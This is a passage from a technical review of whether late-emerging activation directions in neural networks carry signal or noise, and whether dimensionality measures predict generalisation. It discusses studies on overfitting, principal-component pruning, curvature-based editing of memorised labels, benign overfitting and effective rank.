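Deliberately overfitting a language model gives a closer match to Conv4. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned TinyLlama on only 2,000 text samples for 260 epochs without weight decay, until its training loss was close to zero. Its perplexity on validation text rose more than tenfold. Compared with the original model, the participation ratio fell slightly in the middle layers but rose by about 81 in the last transformer block.

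Growth in the activations' overall scale can't explain this rise in dimensionality, because the participation ratio doesn't depend on scale. It may help explain the rise in perplexity, though. The model's first choice was wrong on a fairly stable share of validation tokens, but the model had become much more confident, so part of the rise in perplexity probably came from greater confidence in its existing mistakes.

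The overfitted model also wrote less repetitive text. A language model that always picks the most probable next token often gets stuck repeating itself, and overfitting reduced the share of repeated word pairs from 59% to 14%. To test whether greater confidence alone could explain the drop, Li, Ding and colleagues sharpened the original model's probabilities to the same level, but the repetition remained. They suggest that the extra dimensions help the model distinguish unusual tokens that fit the context.

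They repeated the experiment with news articles and four models. Lexical diversity is the number of different tokens in a text divided by its total number of tokens.

| Model | Change in participation ratio, last block | Lexical diversity before | Lexical diversity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | +64.8 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +51.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | +37.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
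| Gemma-2-2B | +21.0 | 0.26 | 0.78 |

Dimensionality and diversity rose in all four models, but Gemma had the smallest increase in dimensionality and the largest increase in diversity. If the extra dimensions produce the diversity, their number doesn't seem to matter much.

The rise in the last block may be consistent with neural collapse, which makes the last layer of an image classifier lower-dimensional. The number of dimensions left after a collapse depends on the number of classes. A language model's classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and there are tens of thousands of them, more than its last layer has dimensions. Fitting the training data perfectly, which lowers the dimensionality of the last layer in a ten-class network, could therefore raise it in a language model.

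Whether these late directions count as noise depends on the task. The overfitted model was much worse than the original at assigning accurate probabilities to new text, but better at writing varied text when choosing the most probable token at each step. The same expansion accompanied both changes.

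## Do the late directions carry signal or only noise?

Researchers have to intervene to find out whether a late direction carries signal, because timing alone can't show this. They can keep a network from using certain directions during training, or delete them afterwards and see which of the network's answers change.

### Training on the early directions alone

Waleffe and Rekatsinas ran an experiment of this kind in the paper that described Conv4's growing threshold count. They call the compressed networks Principal Component Networks and build them in four steps:

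1. Train a wide network for a few epochs (two, in the case of Conv4).
2. Run PCA on the inputs to each layer and put the strongest components into the columns of a matrix U.
3. Rewrite each layer so that it receives only the coordinates of its input along those components.
4. Freeze U and train the remaining weights to the end.

Let h be the input to a dense layer, written as a row of numbers, with mean μ. If the layer has weights W and constants b, the rewritten layer computes

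$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big((h-\mu)\,U\,\tilde W+\tilde b\big), \qquad \tilde W = U^{\top}W, \qquad \tilde b = b+\mu W.$$

If U contained every component, the layer's output would be unchanged. With fewer components, the layer discards any variation outside them, including variation along directions that grow later. Waleffe and Rekatsinas also remove units that contribute little to the next layer's components.

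In Conv4, the first dense layer kept 50 of 8,192 input directions and 90 of 256 units, so its weights fell from about 2.1 million to 4,500. The whole network's trainable parameters fell from 2,425,930 to 101,810, not counting the frozen numbers in U. Test accuracy rose from 75.16% to 77.25%. The reduced network also beat the original with every other cut-off and starting epoch plotted.

Test accuracy had been 70% at epoch two, so the network gained about seven points without its first dense layer receiving any new direction. This supports the conjecture that the early directions were enough for the later improvement. But the convolutional layers before the dense layer kept training, so the same 50 directions could have come to encode new features or quirks of individual images.

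To locate the gain, Waleffe and Rekatsinas transformed every layer except one, leaving out a different layer each time. When they left out the first dense layer, accuracy fell nearly to that of the original network. Leaving out any other layer made no difference. They conclude that compressing the first dense layer "helps to regularize and prevent overfitting".

That explanation holds even if each discarded direction carries some signal, because cutting the inputs makes memorisation harder either way. A unit with 8,192 adjustable weights can usually match arbitrary targets on thousands of images, whereas a unit with 50 can do so on only about 50. The original network's 75.16% is also about the peak of its test curve, which it reached at epoch five with around 200 directions. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the directions added from epochs two to five than about the hundreds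 added later.

Larger networks gained little or nothing:

| Network | Images | Original accuracy (%) | Compressed accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conv4 | CIFAR-10 | 75.16 | 77.25 |
| Wide ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 93.60 | 93.52 |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 70.99 | 70.27 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 77.52 | 77.64 |

VGG-19 is the most useful comparison with Conv4, because the early dense layers hold most of the weights in both networks. Waleffe and Rekatsinas cut the inputs to VGG-19's first two dense layers to 350 and 400 directions, which removed more than 116 million parameters and lowered accuracy slightly. They had trained VGG-19 with dropout, weight decay and randomly cropped images, none of which they mention for Conv4. If compression works as regularisation, it should add little to a network that is already heavily regularised. But the result would be the same if regularisation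 had kept noise directions from forming.

Holding the number of weights fixed and changing the directions would separate the two explanations. One copy of Conv4 could train on the 50 early directions, another on 50 random ones and a third on 50 that became prominent only at epoch ten. If only the smaller number of weights matters, the three should do about equally well. The paper doesn't include this comparison.

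### Deleting directions from a trained network

Deleting directions after training avoids part of this problem, because the network cannot adapt to having fewer weights. In *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2020) did this to 26 VGG13 networks trained on CIFAR-10. At test time, they projected each hidden layer's output onto its strongest principal components and discarded the rest.

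| Variance kept in every layer (%) | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| 99.98 | +0.05 |
| 99.9 | +0.17 |
| 99.8 | +0.17 |
| 99.6 | +0.05 (not statistically significant) |
| 99.4 | −0.37 |
| 99 | −1.78 |

Removing the weakest directions did no harm and even helped a little. In VGG19, a deeper network of the same family, 1,841 of the 5,860 dimensions across all layers held 99.95% of the variance, and keeping only those didn't measurably change accuracy. Random subspaces of the same size did worse, so the strong components hold more of what the network uses.

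Richter and colleagues take the gain of 0.17 points as evidence of noisy dimensions that don't generalise. The gain is consistent across networks, but it amounts to about 17 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and all 26 networks were tested on the same images. Keeping only the directions that explain 99% of the variance lowers accuracy by ten times the size of that gain, so some directions in the last 1% carry signal, even in an image classifier with only ten classes.

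Saturation leaves out the directions that explain the last 1% of the variance. In the later study that found flat saturation curves during overfitting, Richter and colleagues justify the measure by saying that removing these directions doesn't reduce accuracy. But VGG13 loses accuracy when the projection keeps 99% of the variance, though not when it keeps 99.6%.

Language models rely far more on their weaker directions. Li and colleagues, who tracked effective rank through pretraining, tested models after deleting the 10 or 50 strongest components of the activations, and after keeping only those components. The table gives percentage accuracy on SciQ, where guessing would give 25% because each question has four options.

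| Model | Original | Top 10 deleted | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 deleted | Only top 50 kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1B | 83.8 | 84.9 | 22.5 | 83.5 | 31.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 88.4 | 88.0 | 21.9 | 87.3 | 31.7 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 97.0 | 96.6 | 15.5 | 97.0 | 30.8 |

Deleting the strongest directions barely reduced accuracy. Keeping only the top 10 left accuracy at or below chance, and keeping the top 50 left it only a little above chance. So a low-variance direction can still carry signal, because the next layer can multiply it by a large weight. A direction with variance λ and weight q contributes $q^2\lambda$ to the variance of the result. For example, a direction with a variance of 0.01 and a weight of 20 contributes 4, while one with a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.

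The test is harsh, though, because a model left with ten directions has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens using only ten numbers, and it might fail whichever ten it had. Li and colleagues also did not test deleting only the weakest directions. Their result shows that some components after the fiftieth carry useful information, but not whether the weakest ones do.

Both studies also sort directions by their variance at the end of training, which doesn't show when each direction appeared. One that appeared late may have high variance by then, and one with low variance may have been there from the start.

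### Deleting weights that serve few examples

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It ranks directions in a layer's weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move along a direction. Averaging the curvature over many images separates directions by how many examples depend on them. Weights that store one memorised image have high curvature for that image but hardly any for the others, so their average is low. Weights that many images share have a moderate average.

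Calculating all these curvatures exactly would take too long, so they use an approximation that has a close connection to PCA. Let $v_j$ be the principal directions of a layer's inputs, computed without subtracting the mean, and $a_j$ the strength of the activations along them. Let $u_i$ and $g_i$ be the corresponding directions and strengths for the gradients at the layer's output. Each pair of directions defines one component of the weight matrix W:

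$$C_{ij} = u_i^{\top}W v_j, \qquad \text{curvature}_{ij} \approx g_i\,a_j.$$

Components that take their input from weak activation directions tend to have low curvature, unless the loss is very sensitive to their output. Merullo and colleagues set only the components with the lowest curvature to zero.

They trained an image transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised, then edited two of its layers.

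| | Before the edit (%) | After the edit (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mislabelled training images given their wrong label | 81.6 | 3.5 |
| Mislabelled training images given their true label | 10.5 | 66.5 |
| Accuracy on validation images | 67.0 | 71.7 |

The deleted components fit the definition of noise well, because they helped fit the training labels but worsened predictions on new images. The researchers needed to know which labels were wrong before they could choose the two layers, but the ranking used no labels. A cruder edit that kept only the largest singular values of the same weight matrices removed as much memorisation but raised validation accuracy by less than a percentage point.

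In language models, the same edit removed signal along with memorised text. OLMo-2 7B could recite almost all of a set of passages from its training data word for word before the edit, but only 3.4% of them afterwards. The model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on questions that require recalling facts and 66–74% on mathematics. On one school problem, the edited model wrote out the same working as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Among facts, recall of rare ones fell most. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city hardly changed.

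Few training examples use a direction that stores a rare fact or a memorised label, but a direction that stores a rare fact also helps the network answer new questions about that fact. Counting the examples that use a direction therefore can't distinguish rare facts from memorised labels.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the image experiment with exact curvatures in a smaller network, a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. Keeping only the weight directions with the highest curvature again made the network classify some mislabelled images correctly. The result depended on the layer and on the images used to compute the curvature. In a late convolutional layer, mislabelled images were clearly separated from correctly labelled ones when the curvature came from correctly labelled images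 alone, and less clearly when mislabelled images were included. In another network, which had memorised 500 images of random noise, the first layer separated these images well from ordinary photographs, but the last layer didn't.

Edits that rely on the weight matrices alone have smaller effects. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) describes removing small singular values and adjusting others in dense networks trained on CIFAR-10. With 20% of the labels wrong, test accuracy rose by roughly one percentage point on average. In a pretrained VGG-19, the best gain was about 0.3 points.

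All of these edits select directions by size or curvature, not by when they appeared. The clearest gains also come from networks that, unlike Conv4, were trained on deliberately wrong labels.

### Which components carry the labels?

The theory of kernel methods gives conditions under which weak components should be noise. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and PCA can be run on these similarities instead of on the original numbers. For a hidden layer, the natural kernel multiplies the two inputs' activations unit by unit and adds up the products. Its components are the principal components of the activations, except that the mean has not been subtracted.

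Braun, Buhmann and Müller (2008), in *On Relevant Dimensions in Kernel Feature Spaces*, split the training labels Y into a part G that the inputs can predict and a random part N. The contribution of component m is then

$$z_m = u_m^{\top}Y = u_m^{\top}G + u_m^{\top}N,$$

where the vector $u_m$ lists the component's values on the training examples, scaled to length 1. If the kernel suits the task, the signal term shrinks at least as fast as the component's variance. The noise term doesn't shrink, because independent errors of equal variance spread evenly over all perpendicular directions. Somewhere down the list, noise overtakes signal. A weak component that correlates strongly with the training labels is then probably fitting errors.

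Braun and colleagues demonstrate this on a small artificial problem with two interlocking, banana-shaped classes. They kept the leading components, fitted a linear classifier to the training labels and scored it on new points. Training error kept falling as they added components, up to 400, but test error was lowest with 34 and then rose. Many later components correlated substantially with the training labels, so those correlations alone would have been misleading.

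The theory has two limits when applied to neural networks. The kernel has to suit the task, and the SciQ results suggest that variance in a language model's activations is a poor guide to which directions matter for a given question. The theory also assumes that the kernel doesn't depend on the training labels, but a network's kernel does, because training shapes the activations to fit those labels. In a deep linear network, errors in the labels can produce strong hidden directions, so a trained network can have noise near the top of its spectrum as well as signal near the bottom.

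Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculate how much each component adds to the test error. Suppose there are P training examples, whose labels contain errors of variance σ². A component of variance η is fitted to the degree

$$f = \frac{P\eta}{\kappa + P\eta},$$

which runs from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully fitted). The constant κ is the same for all components and depends on the whole spectrum. If p is the component's share of the true signal, then up to a common factor it contributes

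$$p\,(1-f)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{P}f^2$$

to the test error. The first term is signal the model has missed and the second is noise it has fitted. Every component can therefore carry both.

Rearranging the formula gives the point at which using a component pays off. If we hold κ and the common factor fixed, the component lowers the test error when

$$p > \frac{\sigma^2}{P}\cdot\frac{f}{2-f}.$$

With 1,000 examples and σ² = 1, a fully fitted component is worth using only if its signal exceeds 0.001. For a component fitted only a tenth of the way, the threshold is about 0.00005. So a weak component can be mostly noise and still be worth keeping, because the model fits it only slightly.

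We can't determine p from the spectrum alone. Canatar and colleagues compared two MNIST tasks, telling zeros from ones and telling eights from nines. With the same kernel, the two sets of images had very similar spectra, but the model needed fewer examples to separate zeros from ones. That task had better what they call task-model alignment, with more of its signal in the leading components. Two layers could likewise have the same dimensionality, by any measure based on variances, but differ in how much their weak directions help.

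### Noise that does little harm

A direction can also be pure noise and hardly affect predictions. Bernstein and colleagues work this out in a linear model with r useful features and d useless ones, which they call barcodes because they identify individual examples without saying anything about the class. The model fits n examples by least squares, and some of their labels are wrong. If there are fewer features than examples, deleting the barcodes after the fit reduces the average squared error by

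$$\Delta R = \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1},$$

where σ² is the total variance of the label errors. With 1,000 examples and 10 useful features, 100 barcodes add about 0.11σ² to the error, while 900 add about 10σ².

For Conv4, with 45,000 training images, the formula implies that 500 noise directions would add only about 1% of σ². The test curve could therefore stay flat even if many of the new directions were useless. The estimate is probably too low for a real network, though, because the barcodes in this model are random, while Conv4's directions come from fitting the training labels.

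Deleting weak directions can backfire in the same model. If the barcodes have a variance of 1, a useful feature stands out from them only if its variance exceeds

$$1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}.$$

With 1,000 examples, 10 useful features and 500 barcodes, a useful feature needs a variance above about 1.7 to be separated from the barcodes. A feature with a variance of 1.5 gets mixed up with them, so discarding the lowest-variance directions removes some of that feature too. Keeping every direction gives the lowest error when few labels are wrong, but an intermediate cutoff works better when many are.

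Once there are more directions than examples, adding further directions makes noise less harmful. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) gives conditions under which a linear model can fit every error in its training labels and still predict almost as well as possible. There must be many more directions than examples, and most of the directions must be weak, with a small total variance.

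The formula from Canatar and colleagues shows why. When a model fits its training data exactly, the degrees of fit f across all components add up to P. Suppose that k strong components have f close to 1. The remaining P − k units of fit are then spread over D weak components of equal variance, so each has an f of about P/D if k is small. Adding up the noise terms gives roughly

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{P}+\frac{P}{D}\right).$$

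The benign-overfitting paper has a bound of the same form for unequal variances, with the participation ratio of the weak components in place of D. With 1,000 examples and 20 strong components, the full formula, including the common factor, gives these values:

| Weak directions | Error from fitted noise |
| --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 1.0σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.13σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.03σ² |

The model fits each label error by making tiny adjustments along a huge number of directions. A new input varies randomly along those directions, so the effects of the adjustments on its prediction mostly cancel. In this case, high dimensionality reduces the harm that label errors do to predictions, even though the weak directions contain only noise.

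Conv4's dense layer doesn't meet these conditions, since it has 8,192 inputs and was trained on 45,000 images. If its late directions are noise, they must be harmless for some other reason, such as being few compared with the number of images.

### Storing single examples

Experiments on small networks suggest what the mixture of signal and noise in each direction might look like. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic trained networks to compress inputs with 10,000 features into a layer of two units and then reconstruct them. Each feature was zero 99.9% of the time, so each input had about ten active features.

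With few training examples, the network stored the examples rather than the features, placing each example at its own corner of a regular polygon in the two-dimensional hidden layer. With many examples, it represented five of the 10,000 features at the corners of a pentagon and mostly left out the rest. Between these extremes the arrangement was messy, and the test loss rose to a peak before falling. Henighan and colleagues propose that an overfitted network may use "data point features", each of which recognises one training example, instead of features that many examples share. They call this theory naive and leave open whether it holds for real networks.

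The hidden layer has two dimensions throughout. A polygon of stored examples and a pentagon of general features can each have equal variance in both directions, so PCA can't distinguish them. A network can therefore switch from memorising to generalising without any change in dimensionality.

A single layer can also store a memorised example alongside general features. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the main result, trained the network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network stored the repeated example at one corner of the pentagon and general features at the other four. Deleting either of the layer's two directions would damage both. Jermyn also found that general features appeared once each had occurred about ten times in the training data, whatever the weight decay. If real networks behave similarly, a feature that occurs in only a handful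 of photographs would stay tied to those photographs, even if it would be useful on new ones.

### A direct test

To find out whether late directions carry signal, someone would have to identify them by when they appeared, remove them, and score the network on labels it wasn't trained on. Conv4 is a good place to start.

Identifying them takes some care, because a network can rotate its activations as it trains, and an old feature that has moved to a new direction would look like a new one. Comparing the activations for the same images at two epochs gets around this. Let $h_5(x)$ be the coordinates of image x along the 200 or so leading components at epoch five, and $h_{20}(x)$ its full activations at epoch 20. A linear regression, fitted on training images, predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. The remainder

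$$r(x) = h_{20}(x) - B\,h_5(x) - c$$

is what the network has added since epoch five, where B and c are the regression's coefficients. The leading principal components of r, collected in the columns of a matrix V, are the late directions. Subtracting $VV^{\top}r(x)$ from the activations removes the new part and leaves the old features in place.

The layers after this point have adapted to the late directions, so removing those directions could disrupt the layers even if the directions are noise. The experimenter should therefore score the reduced network twice, once without retraining and once after retraining the dense layers on the training labels. Retraining brings back the ambiguity of Principal Component Networks, because having fewer inputs makes memorisation harder. A control that removes the same number of random directions, with the same total variance, would show how much of the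 effect comes from having fewer inputs alone.

| Training accuracy after removal | Test accuracy after removal | Likely reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls | Stays the same or rises | The late directions are mostly noise |
| Falls | Falls | They carry signal, perhaps with noise |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The network doesn't depend on them |

It would be easier to measure how much test images vary along the late directions, but that wouldn't answer the question, because new images can vary along a noise direction as much as the training images do. If the network has learned to treat fences as a sign of horses, new photographs contain fences too. What matters is whether that variation goes with the correct labels. For a late direction with value a and a class label y (1 for horses and 0 for everything else), the relevant quantity on test images is

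$$\rho^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,y)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

Unlike the variance, ρ² doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, but it still can't replace removing a direction and measuring the effect. A direction may help only in combination with others, or it may repeat what an older direction already provides. In the second case, ρ² would be high even though removing the direction wouldn't hurt performance.

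The effects may be small, so the test needs enough images to detect them. Suppose that removing the late directions corrects the network's predictions on 100 of the 10,000 test images and makes them wrong on 100 others. The difference in accuracy would then have a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, so a single run could detect a change of roughly 0.3 points.

Since most directions probably hold both signal and noise, the experimenter could also shrink the late part instead of deleting it, by subtracting $(1-s)\,VV^{\top}r(x)$ and varying $s$ from 0 to 1. The value of $s$ that gives the best accuracy on validation images should be close to 0 if the late directions are pure noise and close to 1 if they are mostly signal.

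## Does dimensionality predict how well a network generalises?

Most of the evidence comes from studies that measure the dimensionality and performance of many trained networks and compute the correlation between the two (r, which runs from −1 to 1). Some studies find that networks with lower-dimensional activations generalise better and others find the opposite, both with strong correlations. Much of the disagreement arises because studies use "generalise" to mean either recognising new images of familiar classes or learning entirely new classes, and these tasks require different things of a network.

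### Fewer dimensions, fewer errors

Ansuini and colleagues compared 14 publicly available ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets. They used TwoNN, the nearest-neighbour estimator, to estimate the dimensionality of the activations in each network's last hidden layer, using about 2,000 training images from across the thousand classes. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet.

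Networks with a lower dimension made fewer mistakes on test images. The researchers measured top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct class isn't among the network's five best guesses. Its correlation with dimension was 0.94 across all 14 networks and 0.99 among the ResNets. They suggest that the dimension of the last hidden layer could stand in for test performance when no validation images are available.

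PCA didn't show the same relationship. In VGG-16, the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance changed similarly from layer to layer whether or not the network had been trained. The result is therefore weak evidence about the threshold count or saturation.

Fourteen networks is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.82 to 0.98 if the networks were independent, but they come from only three families. The five ResNets differ mainly in depth. Deeper ResNets make fewer errors and have more layers to compress the activations, so depth could lower both the error and the dimension without either affecting the other.

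### New classes reverse the correlation

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for properties of a network that predict how useful its features are for classes it was not trained on. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random starts, using both SGD and a variant of Adam. Every network exceeded 99% training accuracy, and test accuracies ranged from 88% to 95%. They then froze each network, trained a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer to recognise CIFAR-100 classes, and tested that classifier on new images.

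Their "effective dimension" is related to the manifold dimension that Stephenson and colleagues used to study wrong labels. It takes two classes at a time and counts the directions within each class's activations that matter for separating the two. Networks with a lower effective dimension on CIFAR-10 did worse on CIFAR-100. The table gives the correlations with CIFAR-100 accuracy.

| Architecture | Effective dimension | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
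| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| VGG | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| MobileNet | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

These figures come from Chou and colleagues' conference poster. One sentence on the poster reverses the conclusion, giving a larger dimension as the sign of failure, but the poster's plots agree with the paper.

Chou and colleagues interpret a low dimension as overspecialisation. A network that sorts images into ten classes can discard whatever doesn't help with those ten, including details that a different task needs. Hui and colleagues' finding that more collapsed networks were harder to retrain fits this explanation.

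Ordinary test accuracy, rather than effective dimension, was the best predictor when the test used the same CIFAR-10 classes but added noise, fog or other damage to the images. Untrained networks have a very high effective dimension and generalise badly, so a high value is a good sign only among networks that have already learned their task.

Chou and colleagues also tested their measure on 20 architectures for which the PyTorch library offers two sets of trained weights, the newer of which always has higher ImageNet accuracy. For each architecture, they predicted that the version with higher effective dimension and a higher score on a related measure would do better on nine other image collections. For one small RegNet, for example, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 78% to 81% but lowered effective dimension from 11.1 to 8.6, and accuracy at telling aircraft models apart fell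 from 43% to 26%.

The published table covers 14 architectures for which the rule gave an answer, and it was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy would have been right in about a third of them. But the rule selected the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 comparisons. Most of the rule's success could therefore come from one difference between the old and new training recipes. For example, the newer recipes often include label smoothing, which reduced the spread of activations within each class in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

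Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found an effect in the same direction across a more varied set of networks. They studied 568 convolutional layers from 46 networks, mostly ResNets, some trained with labels, some trained without labels, and some untrained. For each layer, they averaged every feature map to a single number and computed the participation ratio from 10,000 images. They then took 50 object categories that were not in any of the training sets, averaged the activations for 50 images of each, and assigned new images to the category with the nearest average. Layers with a higher participation ratio classified the new images better.

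Elmoznino and Bonner, whose main interest was the brain, used linear regression to predict from each layer's activations how 168 recording sites in the visual cortex of two macaques responded to pictures. Higher-dimensional layers predicted the responses to held-out pictures better, even when the comparison was limited to the same layer in differently trained networks. Inputs that vary in many directions give a regression more signals to combine, so this result doesn't mean that the cortex itself is high-dimensional. They also warn against comparing dimensionality across very different architectures, since details such as normalisation layers can change it independently of what a network has learned.

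### How extra dimensions help with few examples

The nearest-average classifier is simple enough to analyse exactly where extra dimensions help. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, derived its error rate from the shape of the activation clouds. Suppose the classifier has seen m examples of each of two new classes, a and b, and receives a new member of class a. It makes an error with probability

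$$\varepsilon_a = H(\mathrm{SNR}_a), \qquad H(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_x^{\infty}e^{-t^2/2}\,dt,$$

where H is the area under the tail of a bell curve. The error is 50% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0, 16% at 1 and 2.3% at 2. The ratio itself is

$$\mathrm{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\lVert\Delta x_0\rVert^2+\dfrac{1}{m}\left(\dfrac{R_b^2}{R_a^2}-1\right)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{D_a m}+\dfrac{\lVert\Delta x_0\cdot U_b\rVert^2}{m}+\lVert\Delta x_0\cdot U_a\rVert^2}}.$$

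- **Signal**, $\lVert\Delta x_0\rVert^2$, is the squared distance between the two class centres, divided by $R_a^2$, the mean squared distance of class a's points from their own centre.
- **Bias**, the other term on top, appears when one class is more spread out. If b is the wider class, the average of its few examples tends to land farther from its true centre, and therefore farther from new members of a. This reduces errors on a and increases them on b.
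- **Dimensionality**, $D_a$, is the participation ratio of class a's cloud. The average of m examples is slightly off, and this does harm if the new image deviates from the class centre along the same line. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the two deviations rarely line up.
- **Overlap**, the two terms with U, measures how much each class varies along the line that joins the centres. More examples give a better estimate of the averages, but they can't change where the new image lies on that line, so the last term isn't divided by m.

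Suppose the two classes are equally spread out and there is no overlap. With five examples per class, a signal of 0.2 and ten equal dimensions, the ratio is 0.71 and the error is 24%. There are two ways to raise the dimensionality to 40, and they have opposite effects.

| Activations of each class | Signal | Dimensionality | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten equal directions | 0.2 | 10 | 24% |
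| The same total variance spread over 40 directions | 0.2 | 40 | 8% |
| The original ten directions plus 30 more, each with the same variance | 0.05 | 40 | 36% |

Spreading the existing variance more thinly has the same effect on the ratio as having four times as many examples. Adding new variance makes each class larger compared with the distance between the centres, and this loss outweighs the gain from higher dimensionality. *When predict can also explain* (2024) also uses the formula to show that, in a model of brain activity, error rises steadily with the amount of irrelevant variation. So the formula gives no reason to think that late noise directions like those proposed for Conv4 are helpful.

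The formula also predicts that dimensionality matters less as the number of examples grows. With unlimited examples and some overlap, only the last term under the square root remains, so the formula no longer depends on $D_a$. Chou and colleagues used hundreds of examples per class and a trained linear classifier, so the formula can explain only part of their result.

Properties other than dimensionality can also separate good representations from bad ones. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) applied the same theory to brain scans and artificial networks. Differences in accuracy between layers of the networks came mostly from dimensionality, but differences between regions of the brain came from the distance between class centres.

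### A quality score without labels

Self-supervised networks train without labels, so researchers would like to choose their settings without labels too. Garrido and colleagues proposed choosing them by effective rank. They trained 110 networks on ImageNet images with five self-supervised methods, then used labels from ImageNet and ten other image collections to measure how useful the features were. For each setting, such as the learning rate or weight decay, they picked the value that gave the highest effective rank. On average, accuracy was less than half a percentage point lower than when they picked the value by labelled ImageNet accuracy.

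A low rank limits how well a linear classifier can fit its training labels. If the activations span only R directions, the classifier's table of scores for all images and classes has a rank of at most R + 1. When R is too small, that table can't reproduce labels from many unrelated classes. Raising the rank above the number of classes doesn't ease this limit any further, and a high rank doesn't guarantee good predictions on new images.

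Garrido and colleagues describe a high effective rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. For example, among networks trained with one method, the one that performed best on a collection of car photographs didn't have the highest rank. They recommend comparing effective rank only between runs of the same method.

The score works well here because effective rank directly detects dimensional collapse, a characteristic failure of self-supervised training in which the outputs settle into a few directions. A classifier that memorises wrong labels fails differently, and its activations may still vary in many directions, so success at choosing settings for self-supervised networks doesn't make effective rank a general test for overfitting.

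### Equal loss, unequal rank

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, provide the strongest evidence against using such scores for language models. They trained 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, on 8 to 128 billion tokens. They mainly measured the effective rank of the output matrix, whose weights turn the last layer's activations into a score for each token.

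Models with a lower loss usually had a higher effective rank, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and almost the same loss, the effective rank varied from about 40% to 80% of its maximum. Among those with 4 million parameters, it varied from about 10% to 80%. The models' loss on programming languages closely followed their loss on ordinary text from the training distribution, whatever their effective rank. After further training on Python code, neither the effective rank nor the original loss reliably predicted performance.

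The training settings explain many of the exceptions:

- Larger batches raised the effective rank, but the loss was lowest at an intermediate batch size.
- Stronger weight decay also raised the effective rank, although the smallest models had their lowest loss with weak weight decay.
- Ending training with a relatively high learning rate preserved the effective rank and made the loss worse.

These results concern weights, so Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the last layer's activations. The effective rank of the activations varied much less between models and didn't predict performance either.

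Kulkarni and colleagues also examined a small Pythia model whose loss rises near the end of pretraining, just as the effective rank of its output matrix drops sharply. Earlier researchers had attributed the rise in loss to the low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a nearly identical model with a different arrangement of its attention layers, and neither change occurred. When they trained that model on fewer tokens in small batches, its effective rank fell substantially but its loss didn't rise. A low rank alone is therefore not enough to make a model deteriorate.

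### Why the correlations disagree

| Study | What the networks had to do | Where dimensionality was measured | Better networks had |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ansuini and colleagues | Recognise familiar classes | Last hidden layer, all classes together | Lower TwoNN dimension |
| Chou and colleagues | Learn new classes | Last hidden layer, within classes | Higher effective dimension |
| Elmoznino and Bonner | Learn new classes, predict brain activity | Convolutional layers | Higher participation ratio |
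| Garrido and colleagues | Learn classes after training without labels | Network output during training | Higher effective rank |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Predict text | Output weights | Usually higher effective rank, with many exceptions |

The task explains much of the pattern. Variation within classes makes it harder for a network to recognise the classes it was trained on, but a new task may depend on that variation. The ImageNet scores of self-supervised networks fit this explanation, because those networks never saw the ImageNet labels during their original training, so every class is new to them.

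The choice of layer matters too, because a study of many convolutional layers and a study of the last hidden layer can reach opposite conclusions about the same networks. In the VGG networks and ResNets that Ansuini and colleagues measured, the TwoNN dimension rose to between 100 and 120 in the early layers and then fell towards the output. Training VGG-16 raised the dimension in the middle layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer. Brown and colleagues found that accuracy was associated with a high dimension early in the network and a low one at the end.

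So can two measures applied to the same layer, since curved data can have a low TwoNN dimension and a high participation ratio.

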